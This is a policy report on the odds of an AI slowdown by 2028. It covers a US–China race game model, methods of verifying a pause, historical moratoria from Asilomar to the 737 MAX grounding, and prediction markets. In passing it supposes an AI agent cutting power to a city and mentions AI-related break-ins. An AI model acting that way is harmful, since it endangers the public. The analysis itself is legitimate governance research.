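Even without a large lead, a country might prefer to stop if it thought racing was dangerous enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out the conditions in a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. In their model, two countries each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. Four parameters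 determine the outcome:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, $C$, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- The uncertainty, $\sigma$, determines how much a lead affects the chance of winning.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. Suppose they are equal, so each has a 50 percent chance. With $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning to 82 percent. If losing control is as bad as winning is good ($C=1$), racing against that rival is worth $0.82 \times (0.85 - 0.15) = 0.57$. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

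| One country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if $C=1$ | Payoff if $C=3$ | Payoff if $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At $C=1$, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Roussel and colleagues call the resulting race Preemption. At $C=3$, the countries are in an assurance game like the one the AI companies describe, and the researchers call this Trust. At $C=10$, pausing is better even if the rival races, and the outcome is Safe Harmony.

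In the fourth outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This requires a large gap between the two countries. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both make the same choice, Subversion occurs when $C$ is between about 1 and 3.7. Above 3.7, both pause.

A country prefers to keep a joint pause when

$$r\,(1+C)\;\ge\;W\,\frac{P_R-P}{P_R},$$

where $r$ is the risk of losing control and $P_R$ is its chance of winning if it races while the other pauses. The fraction on the right is the share of a racer's wins that it owes to racing, here 39 percent. With a 15 percent risk, the country prefers the pause once $C$ exceeds about 1.6. A leader who thought the risk was only 2 percent, and the gain from racing the same, would need $C$ to exceed 18.

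Leaders could therefore switch from racing to restraint if they came to believe that losing control is worse or more likely, or that coming second is more tolerable. In public, Trump takes the opposite extreme on two of these points. He calls the danger a hoax, which implies that $r$ is nearly zero, and says that whoever wins AI wins, which implies that $W$ is 1.

That second belief is open to doubt. A central issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises American policymakers for treating the competition as zero-sum. A country with nuclear weapons and good AI would still have some power after losing the race. If that lowered $W$ to 0.7, a joint pause would be worth keeping once $C$ passed 0.8.

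Sinha argues that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. He is right that fewer chips don't make the laggard more willing to pause. In the model, when the leader's chance of winning rises from even to 90 percent, the laggard will pause only if it rates the harm from a catastrophe at 3.7 or more, up from 1.6. But the larger gap also cuts the laggard's chance of winning against a paused leader from 82 to 33 percent. Chip controls therefore make a reckless rival less willing to stop but also less likely to win, which supports part of Sinha's case and part of Amodei's.

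In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. People in a short game may not behave as governments would, but the result fits a common fear that China would take more risks with safety if it were held back.

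Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk by judgement, after noting that median forecasts of extinction are around 5 percent, while 38 to 51 percent of surveyed researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Sinha mistakenly calls the 15 percent figure a survey median. The model also gives both countries the same view of the risk and leaves out pacing as an option. It assumes that when both countries pause, one of them always wins safely later, but a real pause could end without anyone having learned how to build superintelligence safely.

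The preprint's evidence that governments are growing more worried is fairly weak. It includes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The attack on Hugging Face, which came after the preprint, is better evidence that leaders might change their minds, but Trump made his "hoax" remark after the attack.

### How each side could check the other

In the Trust outcome, a country that pauses while its rival races gets the worst result, so each needs good evidence that the other has really stopped. That is why Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of MIRI's draft agreement. A 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that countries could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. They could use security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached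 to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Many of the technical methods don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

**Counting chips.** Each country would declare its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would compare the list with sales and factory records, then check serial numbers on site. Records for new Nvidia chips are good because one company designs them and very few factories can make them. China's existing stock is harder to count because it includes smuggled chips and chips from Chinese factories, whose production records Beijing would have to open to inspectors.

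**Inspecting data centres.** The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts, and satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors could visit them and compare the number of machines with the electricity they use. All of this is possible today, but permission would be difficult to get because both governments would worry about foreign inspectors learning military and commercial secrets.

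**Telling training from ordinary use.** In pretraining, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to a single model, while chips answering customers' questions work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could therefore limit or monitor the connections between groups of chips. But reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use because the model spends much of its time producing answers. Newer training methods also need less communication between chips.

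A more thorough method is to record every job and have inspectors repeat a random sample on machines they trust. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are forbidden training, repeating 300 of them gives

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

odds of catching at least one. Inspectors would also need proof that the records covered everything the chips did. And they would have to repeat the jobs without learning the weights of the model, which neither country would hand over. Engineers have parts of such a system, but nobody has shown that it works across a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

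**Finding secret sites.** A government that hid 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed could perform $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about nine and a half months. The chips and their cooling would need roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, so a satellite image alone probably wouldn't expose them. Intelligence agencies would have to combine purchase records, electricity data, intercepted messages and informants. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret site would take a far greater risk than an American engineer would.

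| Task | Possible now | Probably needs years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Factory and sales records; serial numbers | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Inspect data centres | Satellites; visits; electricity records | Permanent monitors that both sides trust |
| Identify training | Company records; evaluators on site | Tamper-proof records that protect secrets |
| Find secret sites | Espionage; tracing purchases and power | Reliable detection of small sites |

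### Counting chips or limiting speed

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), through which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in 1972. Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. For a similar reason, the first nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance.

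A cap on chips or computing power is much closer to SALT, but negotiators would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, or restrict research, which is harder to observe. A limit on the rate of progress would avoid that problem, but it would need a measure both governments accept. Scores such as Epoch's wouldn't work because a country could keep its best model secret.

A waiting period is somewhere in between. Inspectors could check the date training ended and the records of which model did which research. But they would need the kind of access to Chinese and American companies that METR has at Anthropic. It is hard to imagine either government granting that to the other's officials before 2028, though they might accept a neutral body. The hardwired pause would make ordinary inspection easier, but only once chips that can't train frontier models had replaced today's.

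A first agreement would therefore be easiest to check if it covered only the largest declared data centres. Such an agreement would leave the hardest problem, research that needs few chips, for later.

### Does an agreement need a disaster first?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators in 2026 and afterwards did not expect a US–China AI treaty on the present course. In 2024 the brothers published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk that the US government commissioned. They told Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly only after an "AI Chernobyl", an accident such as a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million.

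A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, which is a serious obstacle, but other kinds of agreement are easier to approve. Part of the 1972 SALT deal was not a treaty and passed with ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make some commitments without Congress, although the next president can drop them just as easily.

Events so far fit the expectation that leaders will act only after deaths. The attack on Hugging Face and later break-ins led to short company pauses and a government channel, but no limit on training. Even a deadly accident might not lead to a slowdown, though. If an AI agent cut off power to an American city, officials might suspect a Chinese attack, which could make war more likely and a slowdown less likely. Chinese leaders might also see a disaster caused by an American company as America's problem. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution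 distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and an incident channel could help leaders tell which had occurred.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, urged both governments to share their fears about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. It didn't expect a treaty, but it thought recent incidents had created an opening that would be foolish to ignore.

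Even someone who shares the Harris brothers' forecast has good reason to support early work on verification tools. Jeremie Harris says that if Trump demanded that China stop, the United States couldn't yet confirm with confidence that it had. Engineers can't build and test the tools for that in the weeks after a disaster. If the two governments started joint work on them in 2027, an alarmed president in 2028 might be able to check at least the largest data centres. Without that work, the president would have to rely mostly on spies and China's promises.

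## How were earlier technologies held back, and how long did it take?

Governments and scientists have held back valuable technologies, sometimes within days of an accident. They moved quickly when one authority already had the power to stop the work and could easily see whether it had stopped. Rival states took much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests only after more than four years of public alarm, and resumed them less than three years later.

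### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms. In the summer of 1973, biologists at a conference learned that a team had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Several of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, who had already put off similar work of his own because he couldn't rule out a risk to his staff.

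In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues used *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* to ask scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the 1973 experiment and were among the scientists whose work the pause would delay most.

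Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most recombinant DNA projects, issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers. Some experiments also required a strain of bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Amodei's proposal to tie a model's capability to its safeguards works much the same way.

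Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research bans. It is good evidence that they may accept a short pause in a young field that depends on public money. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines, and there was hardly any industry to object, since the biotechnology company Genentech was founded only in 1976. Compliance weakened once money and prestige were at stake. In early 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that NIH had not yet certified. No public agency funds enough frontier AI training to have NIH's power over the researchers.

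### Physicists who asked and lost

In 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret from Germany. A French team published its results that April, and for a time the others saw little point in staying silent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Katja Grace concludes that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, although his efforts probably contributed to later censorship.

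In June 1945, seven scientists on the US atomic bomb project, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Within days, a panel of senior physicists advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Leo Szilard then collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, but it probably never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

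The signers had almost no bargaining power by then, because they had already done the work the government needed. Employees of an AI company who object only after a model is trained would be in a similar position, because the company would already have the model, though they could still refuse to work on its successor.

### A pause on funding and a ban that one man broke

The kind of gain-of-function research that alarmed people makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. In 2011, it emerged that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. The US government acted later, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories in 2014. On 17 October that year, it paused funding for studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals,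 according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*.

The funding pause for gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. It ended when officials had a new framework for reviewing projects, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains. Some experts still thought the framework left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. If Congress stopped frontier training until regulators agreed on safety standards, writing them could easily take until after 2028.

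A long pause was tolerable here because it disrupted little research. It initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted about half of them. HHS, the US health department, describes two projects whose researchers spent their funding on other research while they waited. The pause also didn't cover privately funded work or laboratories abroad that took no American money.

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA, and the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children. In March 2015, leading researchers, including Berg and Baltimore, asked colleagues not to attempt it in patients. Nine months later Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it, and has renewed the ban repeatedly. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him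 to three years in prison, and China has since made the practice a crime. Eighteen scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, but no treaty followed.

The restraint has still been fairly successful, since no wave of similar experiments followed He Jiankui's. A single violation would matter much more in frontier AI, because a company that kept training while its rivals stopped could take the lead.

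### The nuclear test moratorium

Nuclear tests became a worldwide issue in March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban the next year, mostly as propaganda, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests unilaterally, which put pressure on President Eisenhower.

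Before agreeing to stop nuclear tests, Eisenhower wanted to know whether the United States could detect secret ones. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to halt testing for one year (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). All three nuclear powers then carried out more tests in September and October, before the halt began. AI companies that knew the date of a coming limit would have the same reason to start their largest training runs early.

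The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* dates the nuclear testing moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. It lasted almost three times as long as Eisenhower had offered, even though no treaty required it. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960.

The talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, and Khrushchev later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. On the American side, new data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The data made agreement harder, though they turned out to be wrong. Some officials would have accepted an imperfect system that deterred most cheating, while conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one.

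The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed that month. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, so the moratorium may have mainly postponed tests.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, both wanted an agreement on nuclear testing. In July 1963, negotiators took only ten days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them without inspectors. The ban did not cover underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't impede weapons development, and Kennedy had won over his generals by promising them a vigorous programme of underground testing. Kimball and Boese add that public pressure for a complete ban eased once the visible explosions stopped.

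An AI agreement that covered only the largest pretraining runs could go wrong in the same way. Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning and better algorithms, which are harder to detect, while voters might assume the governments had dealt with the problem.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to the American chip controls. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and others, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China's state press has made a similar accusation against Amodei.

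### Two crashes and a meltdown

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying, although it estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

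The American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A government can stop a very valuable product for a long time once it accepts that the product is dangerous. The FAA already had the legal power it needed, anyone could see whether the planes were flying, and Boeing had to satisfy the regulator before they flew again. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary somewhat similar power over AI models. Relying on such a power is risky, because the FAA could have grounded the planes after the first crash and didn't.

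Nuclear power is a less clear example than people often assume. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not license another reactor to operate until February 1980. But utilities went on to complete dozens of reactors already under construction. The industry's troubles also began before the accident. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from the research group AI Impacts, puts the start of the rise in costs from regulation and public opposition at around 1970.

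Some governments reacted more strongly to accidents abroad. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down, and within five months it had a law to close the rest. It could act that fast partly because an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and because a strong anti-nuclear movement had campaigned for decades. France had the same information but kept its reactors.

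### Why some accidents change the law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden harm that pushes an issue up the political agenda. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast. The visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills, and a new law came 17 months after the spill. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland links to its intangible effects and an already highly polarised debate.

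An accident is probably most likely to produce a law when people can see the harm and agree on its cause, and lawmakers already have a proposal to vote on. People could see the oil on seabirds and knew where it came from, and Congress had been debating oil spill bills for years. The harm from Three Mile Island was much harder to see, and both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could interpret it to fit what they already believed.

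The AI break-ins of 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez. They killed nobody and left little for television to show, and the president calls the larger danger a hoax. But legislators now have bills ready, so an AI accident with obvious victims in 2027 could lead Congress to act faster than the same accident would have in 2023. Congress would probably pass whatever was ready, though, and the bills with the broadest support require audits rather than delays.

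Accidents and scandals can also matter long afterwards. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and that critics of deliberately infecting volunteers in medical trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. These events may have changed people's minds, or they may just give arguments to people who had already decided. Regulators have their own reason to remember them, since they are blamed if something they approve goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well.

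### How long restraint took

| Case | Who asked | Who decided | Time from alarm to restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading researchers | The researchers, then NIH | 13 months from the 1973 conference | 7 months, then guidelines |
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | Some of its scientists | President Truman | No restraint | Not applicable |
| Gain-of-function funding | Scientists worried about accidents | US government | 4 months from the 2014 accidents; about 3 years from the bird flu studies | 38 months |
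| Heritable genome editing (US) | Leading researchers | Congress | 9 months | Renewed repeatedly |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Protesters, scientists, the Soviet government | Leaders of three nuclear powers | 56 months from the 1954 fallout | 34 months |
| Limited test ban treaty | Much the same groups | The same three governments | 115 months from the 1954 fallout; 12 from the Cuban crisis | Still in force |
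| US reactor licences after Three Mile Island | Opponents of nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Almost immediate | About 11 months |
| German nuclear power after Fukushima | Anti-nuclear movement | Government and parliament | Days for the oldest reactors; under 5 months for the law | Still in force |
| Boeing 737 MAX (US) | Politicians and unions | FAA | 4.5 months from the first crash; 3 days from the second | 20 months |

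These times depend heavily on which event they are measured from, and measuring from the last event before a decision makes restraint look fast. The gain-of-function pause took four months or three years, depending on which alarm is treated as the start. For AI, by December 2026, more than 44 months had passed since campaigners asked for a pause in March 2023, but fewer than five had passed since the attack on Hugging Face.

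The restraints also differ greatly in severity. Berg and his colleagues postponed two types of experiment while most of biology carried on. Grounding the 737 MAX took a product out of service, but airlines could fly other planes. Only Germany gave up a large existing industry, nuclear power, and it took until 2023 to close its last reactors.

### Which cases resemble frontier AI

| Case | Commercial value at stake | Number of actors | Ease of detection |
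|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Little in 1974 | A small research field | Hard inside a laboratory; easier once researchers published |
| Use of the atomic bomb | None; great military value | One government | Impossible to hide |
| Gain-of-function research | Little | 21 US projects at first | Easy through grants; hard elsewhere |
| Heritable genome editing | Little so far | Many clinics and laboratories | Hard until someone announces a birth |
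| Nuclear tests | None; great military value | Three governments, then four | Easy in the atmosphere; hard underground |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion a year in some countries | Many utilities; usually one regulator per country | Easy |
| Boeing 737 MAX | More than $20 billion | One manufacturer, many airlines | Easy |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Anthropic alone took in $33 billion in nine months | About five US companies and several Chinese ones | Easy for large data centres; hard for what they compute |

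The nuclear test moratorium is the closest precedent for a US-China agreement to slow AI. Both involve suspicious rivals, military advantage and an activity that is only partly visible. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, but a training run produces no such signal. Hatz lists other differences that critics of the nuclear analogy stress, including AI's many civilian uses and the role of private developers.

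The grounding of the 737 MAX is probably the best comparison for a binding national limit. In both cases, a few companies sell something very valuable that a national government could forbid. A pause on training would be easier on customers than the grounding, since they could keep using existing models. But 346 people had died in 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA could work out what Boeing had to fix, whereas nobody can yet give an AI developer a similarly clear list of fixes.

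Asilomar is a poor match for the AI companies, though it is the best-known case of scientists restraining themselves. AI Impacts thinks scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, and doubts that a taboo would work in a field where so many people have already built careers. Taboos can also break quickly. After the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research (deliberately cooling the planet), the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

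### Whether large benefits make restraint impossible

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that one form of geoengineering, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, at a direct cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Yet opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has held back even research on it.

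AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* treats such cases as long pauses that existing institutions have achieved. A reader objected in a comment that AI pays off much sooner than nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy a model within a year.

The objection is strong, and AI Impacts largely concedes its point. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, and vaccine makers might not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. The group says this uncertainty about who would have profited is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, already collect much of the value they create. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that few if any earlier technologies could multiply economic output tenfold. If AI could do so, history would offer even less guidance.

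### The calls that nobody remembers

These cases don't give a reliable base rate, the share of similar past attempts that succeeded, because successful moratoria are more likely to be remembered. Historians write about Asilomar because scientists did stop. If a few chemists had circulated a letter the same year and everyone had ignored it, hardly anyone would know about it.

Suppose people made 100 serious calls for restraint and 10 succeeded. If historians remember 90 percent of the successes but only 20 percent of the failures, they will know of 9 successes and 18 failures, and the success rate will appear to be 33 percent instead of 10. In general, if the true rate is $p$ and historians remember a share $s$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the apparent rate is

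$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

Nobody knows $s$ or $f$, so nobody can work backwards to $p$.

AI Impacts' cases can't supply a base rate either, because its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately looks for technologies that people resisted. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it doesn't measure how often attempts at restraint fail. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment and says that many need much more analysis. Some technologies on any such list may have failed for reasons other than deliberate restraint. Early electric cars, for example, had poor batteries.

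The historical record can also understate how often restraint succeeded, because a company that quietly drops a dangerous project may leave no public trace, and people tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies, including some that contemporaries had thought inevitable. These cases are a good reason not to treat every technology as unstoppable, but they don't show how many calls for restraint failed.

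### What fits into two years

Twenty-five months would have been enough time for most of the domestic restraints in these cases. The FAA and the German government acted within days, Congress passed its oil spill law in 17 months, and the recombinant DNA moratorium took 13. These figures leave out attempts that failed or were still pending, so they can't show that a limit on AI is likely by the end of 2028, only that a government could impose one in time if it wanted to.

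The test ban gives much less reason to expect an agreement with China. A moratorium came nearly five years after the 1954 fallout and a treaty nearly ten years after it, and the treaty left out tests that were hard to verify. The final stage was quick because by 1963 diplomats had spent years arguing over detection and already had a proposal for a limited ban to fall back on. American and Chinese officials have barely begun comparable work on AI, so even a frightening crisis in 2028 would probably come too late for anything beyond a simple pause that either side could end at will.

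## How likely is a slowdown by 2028, and what evidence would change the estimate?

There is roughly a 4 to 12 percent chance of a slowdown large enough to show in the data by the end of 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic have about an even chance of following the same modest limit by then. The United States and China have perhaps a 1 to 5 percent chance of agreeing to restrict frontier training. Few people have published forecasts of these events, and those forecasts depend heavily on what counts as a pause. These estimates are therefore based mainly on judgements about the steps each kind of slowdown would need.

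### What forecasters expected

In early June 2026, bettors on Kalshi, a US prediction market, gave a 10 percent chance that a major AI company would pause research for safety reasons before 2027. The market resolves to yes if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" by then, according to the rule reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* lists the same market at 13 percent but gives no date for that figure.

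By August OpenAI had paused RL training for two weeks. On a plain reading, that pause satisfied the Kalshi market's rule, as did OpenAI's second pause in September and Anthropic's suspension of its riskier RL environments. Kalshi's staff settle the market from reporting in The New York Times, so they have some room to decide otherwise. If they follow the rule as written, anyone who bought a contract for 10 cents in June will receive a dollar.

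The June price contained very little information, though. Traders had exchanged about $5,000 on the Kalshi market since it opened, and $4 in the 24 hours before ClearMarket's snapshot. With so little money in the market, one person could have moved the price by a few points, and nobody stood to earn much by correcting it. By comparison, a Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's share sale had attracted $6 million by late October, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*.

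Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site without betting, answered a stricter question. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered a pause, before 2026 and for safety reasons, of every training run above a certain size, and 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5 percent. Even a one-day pause would have counted, according to *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a copy of the question on which players bet play money. They put the chance at 12 percent, although the two figures may come from different dates.

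The low forecast seems to have been right for 2025. But nine months after the deadline, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, which is very close to what the forecasters had considered unlikely. Metaculus also forecast a 10 percent chance that three or more frontier companies would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026.

In mid-2026 Polymarket traders put the chance of a federal AI safety law before 2027 at 13 percent. Congress had passed none by early December, so that market will probably settle as no.

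On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40 percent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) argues that investors couldn't ignore the number because the traders had real money at risk. The strength of that argument depends on how much money was at risk, which the article doesn't report.

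Anthropic did postpone a pretraining run that autumn, from November to January. A strict judge would say that it did not pause training in October, because it was still training other models and the postponed run had not been due to begin until November. Someone who cared mainly about when the next model would arrive might still count the delay as a pause.

### Why the wording matters so much

Prediction markets often settle bets based on exact wording. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* describes a bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. Kalshi settled it as no because the executive said "Warner Brothers". A bet on whether a company "paused" would be much more open to dispute.

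The few executives who decide whether a company pauses could tell their friends first, and those friends could bet on the decision. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees prediction markets, raised a similar concern about bets on what a person will say in public. It warned that such conduct may not be "externally verifiable", as CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports. Earlier in the year, a White House teleprompter operator had made more than $100,000 from bets tied to Trump's speeches.

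Kalshi forbids people with inside information from trading on the pause question. In June an insider could hardly have made enough money on that market to justify the risk, but a market on a 2027 pause could be much larger. A sudden rise in its price might then be a useful warning of a coming pause, even if the rise came from an insider breaking the rules.

Forecasters have also done badly on AI in general. The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten, which talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. Some experts regard this record as one long run of bad luck, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting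 from how often something happened in the past works poorly for AI.

If the second group is right, forecasts of restraint may have the same fault. Before 2026, leading companies almost never announced training pauses, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have expected none. The Kalshi price fits this explanation, but it comes from a single, thinly traded market.

### Why a sceptic reconsidered

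James Pethokoukis writes Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid technological progress. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026) he gives five reasons for doubting that governments will do much to delay AI:

- He has watched attempts to regulate social media.
- AI could bring enormous benefits.
- American politics is polarised.
- He thinks the Trump administration couldn't carry out a major governance effort.
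- The United States is competing with China.

He also didn't expect profit-seeking companies to slow down unless government led the way. In mid-July he harshly criticized Plan A, the proposed deal with China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, compares the plan to the calls for a pause in early 2023, but he objected mainly to its economics, which include the economy growing by 50 percent in 2032.

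By 29 July, the day after AI company staff published their statement on pacing, he was less sure. In *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, he thought that warnings from executives, opposition to data centres, the attack on Hugging Face and further collective letters might together produce an intentional slowdown. He also noticed that Metaculus and Kalshi forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) kept moving later, despite constant news of rapid progress. He suggested that forecasters may have been assuming a slowdown all along.

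This is a clever idea, but the dates could have moved for other reasons. Forecasters may simply have doubted that impressive test results would turn into AGI. To test his idea, let $u$ be the published chance of AGI by some date, $a$ the chance if nobody deliberately slows down, and $b$ the chance if somebody does. The chance of a slowdown implied by the forecast is then

$$s=\frac{a-u}{a-b}.$$

If $a$ is 50 percent, $b$ is 10 percent and the published forecast $u$ is 45 percent, the implied chance of a slowdown is 12.5 percent. But markets publish only $u$, so anyone using this method has to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately.

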